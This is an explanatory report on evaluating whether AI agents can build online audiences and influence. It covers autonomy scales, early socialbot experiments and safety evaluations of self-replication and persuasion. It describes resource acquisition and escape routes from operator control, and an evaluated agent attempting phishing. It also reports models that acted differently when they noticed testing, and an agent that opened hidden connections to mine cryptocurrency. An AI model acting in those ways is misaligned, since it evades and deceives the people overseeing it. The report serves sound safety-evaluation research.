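# Measuring whether AI agents can build audiences and gain influence online

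## What it means for an agent to build an audience

An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks the actions and ordinary software carries them out. Since 2024, some agents have had accounts on social networks, where they post, reply and gain followers and, in a few cases, money. Researchers who study AI risks want to know how much of this an agent can do on its own, because an agent that can build an audience might use it to get money, helpers or votes.

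AI agents on X (formerly Twitter) have attracted audiences of very different sizes. In early 2026, the most-followed entrant in Social Arena, a contest for AI agents, had 76 followers, according to The Decoder's *A new benchmark pits five AI models against each other*. That account was run by Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from Elon Musk's xAI. Truth Terminal, an account that the researcher Andy Ayrey opened in 2024 for a model he had trained, had about 250,000 followers by March 2025, according to Solana's *Slop World*.

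The second figure is more than 3,000 times the first, but neither measures how good the underlying model is at building an audience. Truth Terminal, which has the larger following, runs on the older and weaker of the two models. Ayrey chose among its outputs, a famous investor gave it $50,000 in bitcoin, and its posts inspired a token that became a craze among cryptocurrency traders. The Daily Dot counted 63,400 followers around the time of that craze, so roughly three quarters of the audience arrived afterwards. Grok's account was only weeks old, and the contest's organisers had not told the agents to chase viral posts.

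Attribution is the problem of working out how much of a result is due to the agent and how much to people, publicity or the platform. Observers easily get it wrong. Early in 2026, agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, seemed to be founding religions and declaring hostility to humanity, and media around the world reported this. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) examined the timing of 226,938 posts, since an agent on a fixed schedule posts at regular intervals unless a person keeps prompting it. Li concluded that people were behind the overwhelming majority of the viral stories.

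### Model, harness and operator

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what should follow. Developers first train it on a huge number of examples from the internet, then adjust it, for instance by rewarding the outputs that people prefer. On its own it can only produce text or, in some cases, images and sound. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the field, therefore distinguishes models, such as GPT-5, from systems, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, filters and web access.

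An agent is a system with a goal, usually written in plain language, along with tools such as a web browser and some form of memory. The report calls the software that connects these to the model "scaffolding", though many people now say "harness", including Arena, which publishes rankings of AI systems. On a social network, the harness might use a timer to start the model once an hour. It would give the model a list of trending topics and the figures for its earlier posts, and the model would respond with a post, a reply or a decision to do nothing. The harness would then carry out that choice through the platform's interface and save a note for next time. A different timer or a better memory could change how the account does even if the model stayed the same, so any test result describes the model and its harness together.

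The operator is the person or organisation that sets up the agent and can instruct or correct it. Operators choose the persona, pay the bills and sometimes delete posts. Their involvement varies widely, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses it to sort agents into five levels. The paper treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a very capable agent that must ask before every step has less autonomy than a simple calculating program that runs unattended. For a social media account, the levels are roughly as follows.

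1. The person plans and writes. The agent suggests wording on request and publishes nothing without a yes.
2. The two share the work. The person edits the agent's plan and takes over some of the replies.
3. The agent plans and runs the account but asks for the person's views, and the person can request changes.
4. The agent comes back to the person only when it is stuck, or when something needs a signature, such as a payment.
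5. The agent makes every decision. The person can read the logs and pull an emergency switch.

Scales of this kind are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses these five levels to sort companies' agents by risk and traces them to a ten-level scale for remotely controlling undersea machines.

Real accounts are hard to place on the scale because "a person approves each post" can describe very different amounts of human involvement. An operator who approves everything adds almost nothing, while one who publishes one draft in twenty is an editor whose taste partly shapes the account. Feng and colleagues argue that an agent that can earn revenue only when somebody clicks "approve" carries about the same risk as one that needs no click. They propose starting with no human help and adding it step by step until the agent passes some threshold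 of success, which shows the least help it needed. An audience test could use the same method, but only if someone logs what the humans did.

There is some disagreement about whether any agent has reached level five, the top of the scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, repeats a 2025 judgement that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. The agents in Social Arena choose and publish posts without human help, which looks a lot like level five, but people opened the accounts and wrote the prompt. Whether these agents qualify depends largely on whether "fully autonomous" excludes that human setup.

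### Six outcomes that pass for influence

Reports about AI accounts tend to use "influence" for whichever number is largest. The word is applied to at least six outcomes, which support different conclusions.

- Reach is how many people a platform showed a post to. Platforms usually publish views instead, and one person can account for many views. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) found that short clips of Danny Bones, an AI-generated rapper whose accounts promote far-right figures in Britain, had drawn more than 2.7 million views. That establishes that recommendation systems and other users passed the clips around. It leaves open whether anyone was persuaded, and whether software or a team of people did the work.
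- Following is how many accounts have chosen to receive future posts. It is better evidence of lasting interest than a view is, but a follow costs nothing, and some followers are themselves automated accounts.
- Engagement covers likes, replies, shares and other visible reactions. It shows that people noticed. Mockery counts the same as praise.
- A persuasion effect is the change in belief or behaviour that a message causes, and nobody can see it without a comparison group. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, had some people talk with a chatbot that argued for giving illegal immigrants in-state college tuition, while others watched an unrelated video. Support was about 13 percentage points higher in the chatbot group straight afterwards, and about 5 points higher five weeks later. No count of likes could have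 produced either figure.
- Money is harder to fake, and it can buy things. Its source matters: a speculator who buys a token in the hope of selling it next week has not come to believe anything the account posted. The market price of a token is also a poor guide to what its holder could actually spend.
- Standing in a community means that other members ask the account for advice, defer to it or trust it with permissions. This may be the most useful kind of influence for an agent to have and is the hardest to count. It builds slowly, and members may withdraw it on learning that the account is an AI.

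The measures can rank agents differently even within a single contest. When Grok's account had the most followers in Social Arena, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the most views, about 86,000.

### From a view to a donation

Chen and colleagues borrow a two-step model of persuasion from the political scientist John Zaller, in which people have to receive a message before they can accept it. An account that wants donors or activists needs people to go through more steps. The platform has to show someone the post, and that person has to stop scrolling to look at it, follow the account, come to believe something it posts, and finally act or donate. Some people skip a step (a stranger can donate on a whim), but most drop out before the last one.

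Some invented numbers show how steep this is. Suppose an agent's posts get 100,000 views, 0.1% of views lead to a follow, and 1% of followers donate. Then

100,000 × 0.001 = 100 followers, and 100 × 0.01 = 1 donor.

The rates multiply, so the final count doesn't distinguish an agent from one with twice the reach and half the appeal. Luck also matters a lot at this scale. If each of the 100 followers independently has a 1% chance of giving, the chance that nobody gives is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. The chance of two or more donors is about a quarter. Two identical agents could therefore easily finish with none and two, and it would be a mistake to rank them by that difference. In practice luck has an even larger effect, because followers do not arrive independently. One repost from a celebrity can bring thousands.

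The invented follow rate is fairly close to the little real data available. No agent in Social Arena had more than 76 followers, so Claude, with 86,000 views, had gained fewer than one follower per thousand views.

Chen and colleagues ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk with a political chatbot. It reached 8,253 users. In 102 conversations the person typed at least one statement, and in 73, under 1% of the number who saw the advertisement, they typed at least two. Chen and colleagues assume that these conversations persuaded people as much as the survey experiment did after five weeks, in which case the advertisement changed about four minds. They suspect that even this response was unusually high because a university ran the advertisement. A laboratory study that pays participants for their attention skips the step of attracting an audience, so it can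 find a large effect that hardly anyone outside the laboratory would encounter.

### Being able to and tending to

Developers and governments test AI models for dangerous capabilities, which *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) defines as abilities that suggest a capacity to cause great harm. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model has such abilities. Whether the model tends to use them is a separate question about its propensities, which *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) defines as systematic tendencies in behaviour. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls for measuring capabilities to establish what harm is possible and propensities to estimate how likely it is.

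In experiments, models' capabilities have done little to predict their tendency to cause harm. *VirtualCrime* (2026) tested models in simulated crimes and found that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were almost equally good at carrying out individual steps, but differed widely in their tendency to do more harm than the task required. *PropensityBench* (2025) offered models dangerous tools, put them under pressure, and found that general capability had little to do with how safely they behaved. Both studies used simulations, and a model might act differently with real people. Still, their results make it unwise to infer either property from the other.

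A low follower count may reflect what an agent tends to do rather than what it can do. Marino and Juels give the example of an agent with the goal of maximising retweets, which might learn that the most efficient method is to be a toxic troll. Suppose two agents are equally good at trolling, but one trolls and draws a crowd while the other posts politely about animal behaviour and gets 76 followers. The second agent's count is reassuring as a measure of tendency but nearly worthless as a measure of capability, because the agent never tried its best method. A serious capability test would have to ask the agent for its best effort, give it a good harness and allow several attempts. Even then, failure would be weak evidence of safety. *The Singapore Consensus* acknowledges that current tests generally cannot rule out a harmful capability.

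### Three routes from an audience to harm

Most popular accounts are harmless, so it takes a further argument to treat audience-building as a dangerous capability. There are three main ones.

The first concerns money, which an agent could use to rent computing power and run copies of itself that its operator does not control. Marino and Juels regard the ability to acquire cryptocurrency as practically the same as the ability to acquire resources, and as a step towards self-replication. Some evaluations of self-replication already check whether a model can set up a Bitcoin wallet. However, exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money often check identities, and Marino and Juels accept that this weakens their case. It is also unclear whether building an audience is a good way for an agent to make money, since one donor per 100,000 views would not pay for much computing and the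 agent could trade or do paid work instead.

The second route is through people who act on the agent's behalf. Followers can do things an agent cannot, such as sign a lease or walk into a building. Marino and Juels worry in particular about smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that release a payment automatically once someone meets the conditions. A stranger could do a job for such a payment without knowing that the employer was an AI. People might also help without pay. In *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, an interview with Agnew, Ayrey credited his own model with persuading him to act for it "through the sheer force of its humor and stickiness". This is one man's account of his motives, and he had reasons to enjoy telling it that way. A single devoted follower with the right passwords could matter more than a quarter of a million casual ones, and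 a follower count wouldn't show this.

Politics is the third. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) includes among its catastrophic scenarios a sustained campaign of AI-powered disinformation that erodes people's shared understanding of reality until democratic institutions fail. There is little evidence for anything on that scale. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted views of Danny Bones, but views are only the first step toward influence. Chen and colleagues concluded that chatbots were not a substantially greater threat than existing campaign methods, but they tested Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have long since surpassed, and they did not test what happens when someone floods a social network with AI accounts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls for more research under realistic conditions and notes that ethical concerns make such research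 difficult.

The political route, unlike the other two, also needs very little from the agent. A model that runs copies of itself or recruits its own helpers has escaped its operator's control, or is close to doing so. In politics, the operator can supply the motive and the money and have the final say over every post, and the harm would be just as real at level one as at level five. A test of this route would have to measure how much the agent adds to what the same people could have done without it.

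## Automated accounts before language models, 2011–2017

Researchers were counting the followers of automated accounts long before language models could write a convincing post. They called these accounts socialbots, programs that take part in a social network as if they were ordinary users. These crude programs picked replies from a list, copied other people's posts or, in one case, posted nothing for more than a year, yet many gained friends and followers. Hardly any of that success can have come from the software's intelligence, so these experiments give a rough baseline for today's AI agents. An agent that gains no more followers than a 2011 script has probably not shown much skill of its own.

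### The Socialbots contest

In February 2011 the Web Ecology Project, a group of technologists, held a Twitter contest with a $500 prize. Three teams each had two weeks to write a bot and two weeks to run it on the same 500 Twitter users, with one day in the middle for changing the code. *Socialbots* (Hwang, Pearce and Nanis, 2012) contains the winners' account of the rules. A team earned one point whenever one of the 500 users followed its main bot, and three points whenever one of them mentioned the bot in a tweet. If Twitter disabled the bot after spam reports, the team lost 15 points but could continue with a new one.

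The winning bot, from New Zealand, posed as a cat lover named James M. Titus. It followed all 500 targets at the start, and 75 followed it back within a day. For the second week, its makers programmed it to ask people random questions, such as whether they had any pets (On the Media, *Twitter Bots*). If someone replied, the bot waited a couple of hours and sent a stock phrase like "sweet as" or "lolariffic". Some of these conversations lasted half a dozen exchanges.

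| Team | Targets who followed | Mentions by targets | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMPT (James M. Titus) | 107 | 198 | 701 |
| Growth20 | 99 | 28 | 183 |
| MS-UK (Sarah Balham) | 119 | 17 | 170 |

The bot with the most followers came last in the competition, as its programmer described in *What Losing a Socialbots Competition Taught Me About Humans & Social Networking* (2011). The team had invented a graphic designer in London and written 20 different days of her life for the program to choose from, but had given it no way to hold a conversation. This bot would have come second if a mention had been worth one point instead of three. James also gained points from a rival team's attempt to expose it. That team set up another bot to warn the targets that James was automated, and people then asked James whether this was true, which counted as a mention.

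Between 20% and 24% of the targets followed each of the three bots, even though the bots had very different personas and methods. This suggests that many of the followers were accounts that would follow almost anyone. Some may have been bots, since the London bot's programmer estimated that at least 60 of the 500 targets were automated.

Hwang and two colleagues then tested whether bots could lead humans to connect with each other. They tracked 2,700 Twitter users for 33 days without bots and 21 days with them, according to CIOL's *Twitter bots create social links*. Communications of the ACM reported a 43% rise in follows between humans once the bots arrived, but anything else that changed between the two periods could also have contributed to the rise. In *Understanding The Impact Of Socialbot Attacks In Online Social Networks*, Mitter, Wagner and Strohmaier (2013) concluded from a bot experiment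 on Twitter that external factors may play an important role in who links to whom.

### Strangers on Facebook

Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues (2011), in *The Socialbot Network*, ran 102 bots on Facebook for eight weeks. Making connections there should be harder for bots than on Twitter, because a Facebook friendship needs the other person's consent and most people use the site for friends and family. The bots posted random quotations and sent friend requests to 5,053 randomly chosen users, of whom 976 (19.3%) accepted. They then sent requests to 3,517 friends of their new friends, of whom 1,921 (54.6%) accepted.

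Boshmaf and colleagues explain the difference by triadic closure, the tendency of two people who share a friend to become friends themselves. A mutual friend makes a stranger look like someone the user might know. The acceptance rate rose with the number of mutual friends and reached about 80% for people who had many of them. The paper's abstract gives a success rate of "up to 80%", but that was the ceiling. Overall, the bots made 3,055 friends from 8,570 requests, or 36%. (The two stages add up to only 2,897, so the total may include some of the 331 requests that users sent to the bots.)

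The jump from 19% to 55% probably overstates the effect of having a mutual friend. Among the users chosen at random, those with more friends were more likely to accept a stranger. Someone with 1,000 friends is also far more likely than someone with 10 to be a friend of a friend. The people in the second stage would therefore have accepted more often than the random users even if none of them had looked at the mutual friends.

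When a user accepted a bot's friend request, the bot could see information that the user had hidden from strangers. Before the experiment, the bots could see an email address for 2.4% of the people they later befriended, and afterwards for 71.8%. Such data is valuable to criminals even if nobody reads the bot's posts. Facebook blocked 20 of the 102 accounts, all 20 of them with female profiles, after users flagged them as spam.

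### The silent visitor

*People are Strange when you're a Stranger* (Aiello, Deplano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program that became famous by accident on aNobii, a social network for book lovers. The researchers had written a crawler, a program that visits web pages to collect data, and given it an empty profile named lajello. In July 2010 aNobii changed its default settings so that every visit left a trace in the visited user's guestbook. The crawler visited the whole network about twice a month, and people started writing to it.

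The crawler's account on aNobii eventually received 2,435 public messages from 1,263 people. Only one member of the site, a well-known writer, had received messages from more people. The account also had 211 incoming connections, which put it in the top 0.3% of a network of about 180,000 users. When Aiello and colleagues stopped the crawler in February 2011, the messages almost ceased, and when they restarted it in September, the messages resumed. This is good evidence that the crawler's visits caused the attention. But the visits had this effect only because aNobii announced them, so the platform contributed at least as much as the program.

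In November 2011 the researchers tested whether popularity had given the bot any influence. It sent about 3,000 users a message suggesting a person to add as a contact. For some users, software had picked someone they seemed likely to befriend, and the others got a random suggestion. Over the next 36 hours, 361 users added at least one contact, and 52% of them added the person the bot had suggested.

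Aiello and colleagues report a success ratio of 52%, which excludes everyone who ignored the message and added nobody. The bot persuaded at most about 190 people, or roughly 6% of those it wrote to. Some of them might have added the suggested person anyway, because the software was designed to predict friendships and there was no control group for whom it made predictions that the bot didn't send. The random suggestions are a better test of the bot's influence, since hardly anyone adds a random stranger unprompted. They produced 11% of the successes, or about 20 people.

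People who had already written to lajello were more likely to take its advice, which the researchers see as a sign that popularity brings influence. That may be right, but people who write to an empty profile are probably more sociable than average to begin with.

The site's administrators suspended the account soon after the messages went out. By then users had formed a 102-member group to defend it and a 72-member group to complain about it. Others had set up silent, empty profiles of their own, and these soon attracted attention too.

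### Influence scores

By this time several companies were publishing scores meant to measure influence better than follower counts. The best known was Klout, which rated people from 1 to 100 using a secret formula based partly on their followers, how often others reposted their messages and how influential those others were. Messias, Schmidt and colleagues (2013), in *You followed my bot! Transforming robots into influential users in Twitter*, built simple bots to test Klout and a competitor, Twitalyzer, and found that simple strategies were enough to become "influential" on both.

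In an earlier study, one bot reached a Klout score of 37.5 and another reached 12.3. Fabricio Benevenuto, a computer scientist who worked on the study, scored 27. *Reverse Engineering Socialbot Infiltration Strategies in Twitter* (Freitas, Ghosh and colleagues, 2014) gives these figures and reports a later experiment in which Benevenuto also took part. The best bot in that experiment scored 42 after a month, more than some of the academics on the committee of a conference about social networks. Klout's formula rewarded visible reactions and did not measure whether anyone had changed their mind.

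### Which features mattered

James M. Titus differed from its rivals in persona, posting habits and how readily it talked to people, so no one could tell from the contest which of these made people respond. Freitas and colleagues addressed this problem with a factorial design, which tests every combination of the features under study. They created 120 Twitter accounts and ran them for 30 days, varying four factors.

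- Half the accounts had male profiles and half had female ones.
- Busy accounts became active at random intervals of up to 60 minutes, and quiet ones at intervals of up to 120 minutes.
- Half the accounts only copied other people's tweets. The rest also used a Markov generator, a program that strings words together according to how often they follow one another in a sample of text.
- Each account had one of three sets of 200 target users: random people, people who tweeted about software, or software developers who were closely connected to each other.

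This makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 combinations, with five accounts for each. Because every account contributes to every comparison, the researchers could compare 60 male profiles with 60 female ones, then regroup the same 120 to compare busy accounts with quiet ones. They could also detect interactions, in which the effect of one feature depends on another.

Within each target group there are eight combinations of gender, activity and writing method. Freitas and colleagues gave each feature a value of −1 or +1 (quiet is −1 and busy is +1, for example) and fitted the equation

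y = Q₀ + Q_G·x_G + Q_A·x_A + Q_P·x_P + interaction terms,

where y is the average number of followers for a combination and Q₀ is the average over all of them. Q_A is half the gap between busy and quiet accounts, and Q_G and Q_P do the same for gender and writing method. Squaring the effects and dividing each by the total gives the share of the variation that belongs to each feature.

| Target group | Gender | Activity | Writing method | Interactions |
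|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random users | 7.4% | 53.8% | 12.4% | 26.4% |
| Users who tweet about software | 4.0% | 72.7% | 2.8% | 20.6% |
| Connected developers | 20.5% | 49.3% | 2.0% | 28.2% |

Activity had the largest effect in every group. Gender made little difference except among the connected developers, who were more likely to follow female profiles. *Does Homophily Make Socialbots More Influential* (2019), a later experiment that ran for 40 days, also found no noticeable effect of gender. Bots gained the most followers when they targeted people with a shared interest, and the fewest when those people were also connected to each other.

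Writing quality seems to have mattered very little. The Markov generator produced sentences like "take me to fernandos and you'll see", yet the accounts that used it gained slightly more followers than those that copied humans, and many more replies and reposts. Freitas and colleagues suspect that the nonsense blended in because tweets were often so informal and ungrammatical.

Each row of the table adds up to 100%, apart from rounding, because an equation with eight coefficients always fits eight averages exactly. Any chance difference between accounts therefore shows up as the effect of some feature. A share of 4% could easily be noise, but an effect that accounts for about half the variation or more in all three groups is harder to dismiss.

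Even that effect is hard to interpret, because the researchers created all 60 busy accounts before any of the quiet ones. Twitter suspended 38 accounts during the month, most of them among the last created, and the analysis covers only the remaining accounts. "Activity" included following people as well as posting. The busy accounts may have done better partly because they were older or followed more people.

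It is also unclear how many of the followers were human. The accounts received 4,999 follows from 1,952 users. The researchers had checked by hand that their 600 targets were human, but at least 1,352 of the followers were not among those targets.

### From followers to behaviour

In *Evidence of Complex Contagion of Information in Social Media* (2017), Mønsted, Sapieżyński and colleagues used Twitter bots to study how behaviour spreads. Students at the Technical University of Denmark built 39 bots. By November 2014 these had about 25,000 followers in total, counting people once for each bot they followed. The bots then promoted eight hashtags that were new to Twitter, such as #getyourflushot and #HowManyPushups, and the researchers recorded which followers retweeted the messages.

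The researchers wanted to choose between two theories. In simple contagion, an idea spreads like a virus, and each exposure has the same independent chance ρ of success. The probability that someone retweets after k exposures is then

P = 1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ.

If ρ is 1%, five exposures give a probability of about 4.9%, whether they come from one account or five. In complex contagion the number of different accounts matters instead. Mønsted and colleagues used an S-shaped curve,

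P = ρ_low + (ρ_high − ρ_low) / (1 + e^(−w(κ − κ₀))),

where κ is the number of different accounts from which someone has seen the message, κ₀ is a threshold and w sets how steeply the curve rises near it. Someone who hears from one account five times stays at κ = 1.

The researchers could not observe which tweets people saw, so they assumed each tweet had some probability of being noticed and repeated the analysis for many values of that probability. Complex contagion fitted the data better at every value, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. *Complex Contagions* (2017), a review of a decade of research, cites the experiment as showing that bots can start the spread of a new hashtag.

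The bots introduced brand-new hashtags, so users could not have seen them elsewhere first. But users still chose how many bots to follow. Someone who follows six bots is probably more willing to share things than someone who follows one, which could explain part of the pattern. The bots also relied on students to write the original tweets about each hashtag. If the finding is right, though, an operator with dozens of accounts could get people to act when a single account posting just as often could not. A test that gives an agent only one account would then underestimate what it could do with many.

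### Followers in exchange for follows

The 39 bots gained their 25,000 followers by following people who were likely to follow them back. Each bot followed 100 to 200 accounts a day, choosing those with few followers or with "followback" in their profiles. After 24 hours it unfollowed any that had not followed it back.

Twitter users had been trading follows like this for years. *Who is Tweeting on Twitter* (2010) already describes bots that added people at random in the hope that a few would follow back. According to *Nepotistic Relationships in Twitter and their Impact on Rank Prestige Algorithms* (2010), spammers got their followers from a group of about 100,000 accounts that routinely followed back. Researchers called people who collect followers through such exchanges "social capitalists". *Identifying the Community Roles of Social Capitalists in the Twitter Network* (2014) found that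 they made up 70% of the users with more than 10,000 followers in the network it examined. *A community role approach to assess social capitalists visibility* (2015) points out that these methods do not depend on producing relevant content.

If a bot follows 150 people a day and 20% of them follow back, which is close to the rate at which random Facebook users accepted friend requests from strangers in 2011, it will have 900 followers after a month even if nobody reads its posts. The Danish bots, which ran on a script from 2014, averaged about 640 followers each. That is more than eight times as many as the most-followed agent in Social Arena had in early 2026, but it doesn't show that the bots wrote better posts. Follower counts are only comparable between accounts that had the same opportunity to trade follows, and the same is true of influence scores that include followers.

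Twitter's written rules eventually prohibited most of this. By 2016, the only automated following Twitter allowed was following back users who had already followed the account. Twitter's *Rules and best practices* banned automated following of strangers and automated unfollowing in 2017. Its *Automation rules and best practices* also prohibited running several automated accounts for overlapping purposes, except for projects Twitter considered beneficial to the community. An experiment that openly repeated the Danish method would now break these rules, although the rules do not show how often Twitter enforced them.

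Klout closed in 2018, and in 2023 Twitter began charging for most automated access, which made large experiments more expensive. Followers also matter less for reach than they did in 2014, because recommendation systems now show people many posts from accounts they do not follow. A post from an agent with very few followers can therefore be widely seen, and a bot's posts may reach almost none of its 900 traded followers.

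## How gaining influence became a safety test, 2023–2026

The builders of socialbots mostly wanted to learn how people behave online, but AI developers became interested in influence in 2023 because a model able to gain it might do serious damage. That May, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed that developers test models for dangerous capabilities before deciding whether to train them further or release them. The paper's 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes. Three of the nine capabilities they listed relate to influence.

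- Persuasion and manipulation covers shaping people's beliefs, in conversation or through social media posts, and getting people to do things they otherwise wouldn't.
- Political strategy is the social modelling and planning that somebody needs to "gain and exercise political influence" in situations with many actors.
- Self-proliferation includes earning money independently, for example through online piecework or ransomware, and spending it on computing power to run more AI systems.

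An agent that set out to build an audience would need some of each, along with long-horizon planning, which the paper lists separately. Shevlane and colleagues expected the riskiest scenarios to combine several capabilities, and they pointed out that a user or a hired worker could supply a missing one. But the early tests mostly measured one capability at a time and did not cover building an audience. The proposal for measuring political strategy was particularly weak. The only measure the paper suggests is a high score in forecasting competitions about world affairs, and plenty of good forecasters have no political influence.

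Persuasion belongs on the list because Shevlane and colleagues define extreme harm broadly. Their examples include tens of thousands of deaths and hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but also disruption of the social and political order, such as a serious decline in the quality of public discourse. They left out "structural" risks, which depend especially on how an AI system interacts with wider social and economic forces, because tests of a model reveal less about those. Influence is partly structural, since it depends on the model's skill at argument but also on the size of its audience, which is affected by the platform and everyone else who is posting.

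In the first tests, researchers supplied the model's conversation partner. Google DeepMind had a game called "Make-me-say", in which a model had to steer an unsuspecting partner into using a particular word. For its technical report *Gemini* (2023), Google tested whether its new family of models could persuade or deceive people in one-to-one conversations.

### Money, copies and a phishing email

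ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center that later became the separate organisation METR, worked on self-proliferation. It tested GPT-4 and Claude before their wide release, and Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, describe a fuller set of tests. They wanted to know how close agents were to "autonomous replication and adaptation", which they define as four abilities:

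1. making money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime
2. using money or other resources to get more computing power
3. installing itself on new systems and improving itself
4. noticing when a strategy has failed and trying another.

The definition does not require the model to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because Kinniment and colleagues wanted a threshold that would still be useful if a thief had already leaked the weights.

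The team picked 12 tasks that it believed were easier than full replication. An agent capable of replicating should manage most of them, so failure on these tasks is evidence that an agent can't replicate. Success on all 12 would have been much weaker evidence that it could. Releasing an agent onto the internet to see whether it multiplied would have been reckless, and in 2023 it would almost certainly have failed without teaching the team much.

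The team built four agents, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on Claude 1.3, and ran each on every task. A human overseer watched every run, checked actions that would affect the outside world and graded the result as complete, partly complete or incomplete. When a model refused, the overseer replaced a sentence like "I cannot complete this task" with one announcing a plan, which usually got the model to continue. Overriding refusals is a direct way to measure what an agent can do separately from what it tends to do.

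One of the hardest tasks was to use a phishing email to get the password of a Harvard student who had agreed to take part. Over more than a hundred actions, the agent researched a different person with the same name, wrote an invitation that flattered that person's work, and then tried to build a fake Harvard login page. About 6% of its actions were refusals that the overseer had to override. The agents finished only the easiest tasks in the set, and Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from being able to replicate. They also warned that better harnesses or further training could produce much more capable agents from the same models.

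Making money comes first in the definition, but none of the 12 tasks required an agent to earn any. The closest task was setting up a Bitcoin wallet, which lets an agent hold money. The agents often failed to sign up for services such as email, so the researchers gave them working credentials for most tasks. That makes sense for testing the later steps, but an agent that can't open an email account will also struggle to open a social media account.

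The phishing test worked because overseers could intercept the emails and answer as the student would have. This method doesn't extend to an audience, because nobody can convincingly play thousands of strangers whose reactions to one another decide whether a post spreads.

### RepliBench and the price of a failed step

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, has since divided self-replication into smaller parts. Its benchmark, RepliBench, has 20 evaluations, and the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of them. They cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it and staying there. The tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the "know your customer" checks that financial services use to confirm someone's identity.

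In early 2023, the best model succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 evaluations of self-replication. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models were best at the early stages, getting computing power and money, which are the stages closest to audience-building. They were worse at copying themselves and keeping their access.

The institute thought in 2025 that models were still unlikely to replicate under real conditions, because they would have to complete several actions in a row without anyone noticing. Some invented numbers show why a score of 60% is so hard to translate into a risk. Suppose replication takes five independent steps and an agent has a 60% chance at each. With one attempt per step, its chance of completing all five is

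0.6⁵ ≈ 8%.

If it can try each step up to three times, its chance at a single step rises to 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, and its chance of completing all five is

0.936⁵ ≈ 72%.

The same agent may be likely or unlikely to succeed, depending on whether a failed identity check locks the account. A benchmark that scores each step separately cannot show which is the case. The institute's tests also cover only models released up to October 2025, and today's models are considerably better at long tasks.

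Payment in cryptocurrency could remove some of the obstacles that RepliBench tests for, since an agent that earns and spends on a blockchain may never need an exchange that checks identities. Marino and Juels want developers to test agents' blockchain skills before release. They also describe a ready-made agent called Token Launcher, whose makers advertise that it issues tokens, "creates viral campaigns" and builds communities. This product combines fundraising with audience-building, whereas RepliBench's tasks on money and computing power don't require the agent to win over the public.

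There is less evidence about what agents do without instructions. The UK AI Security Institute found no sign that models were spontaneously trying to copy themselves. It also searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests for models that reasoned about deliberately doing badly, which would make low scores misleading, and found none. A few models did notice that they were being evaluated and behaved differently. Marino and Juels mention that Alibaba researchers found an agent they were developing had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. This doesn't contradict the Institute's finding about copying, because the agent was gathering resources rather than replicating, but an evaluation that looks only for copying would miss it.

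### OpenAI adds persuasion, then removes it

In December 2023, OpenAI wrote several of these capabilities into company policy. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* set up four categories of catastrophic risk: persuasion, model autonomy, cybersecurity, and weapons such as biological agents. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored "medium" or below in every category once safeguards were in place, and would continue developing it only if it scored "high" or below.

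| Level | Persuasion | Model autonomy (main examples) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | As persuasive as a low-quality article | Takes single actions on explicit instruction |
| Medium | As persuasive as a typical op-ed or a conversation with an ordinary person | Chains actions together and acquires resources, for instance by completing a job on the freelance site Fiverr |
| High | As persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" | Does open-ended machine-learning work that would be a significant step towards self-improvement |
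| Critical | Persuasive enough to make almost anyone act against their natural interest | Survives and replicates profitably with minimal human instruction |

OpenAI's reasoning about persuasion was largely economic. Strong persuasion is normally rare because it takes a lot of human effort, but a model can produce persuasion up to its own level with almost none. This is a sensible argument about the supply of messages, and most of the scale compares the model's messages with human ones. The "high" level is different because somebody who changes a whole country has followers, allies and access to the news as well as a gift for argument. A model could write equally good speeches but have no audience, and the scale gave no way to tell whether such a model had reached that level. OpenAI called its thresholds speculative.

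Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, has no persuasion category. Under this version, OpenAI reserves its closest attention for capabilities that meet five criteria.

- There is a plausible route from the capability to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- Tests can measure the capability in a way that closely tracks that harm.
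- The harm would be severe under a plausible scenario.
- It is "net new", so that nobody could have caused it in the same way, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
- It is either immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI gave several reasons for the removal. Its rules already banned using its products to manipulate political views, and its staff investigated misuse, including influence operations. It thought many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, such as laws and technical standards for recording where content came from. Finally, it said persuasion did not fit the five criteria, and referred to its definition of severe harm without addressing each criterion.

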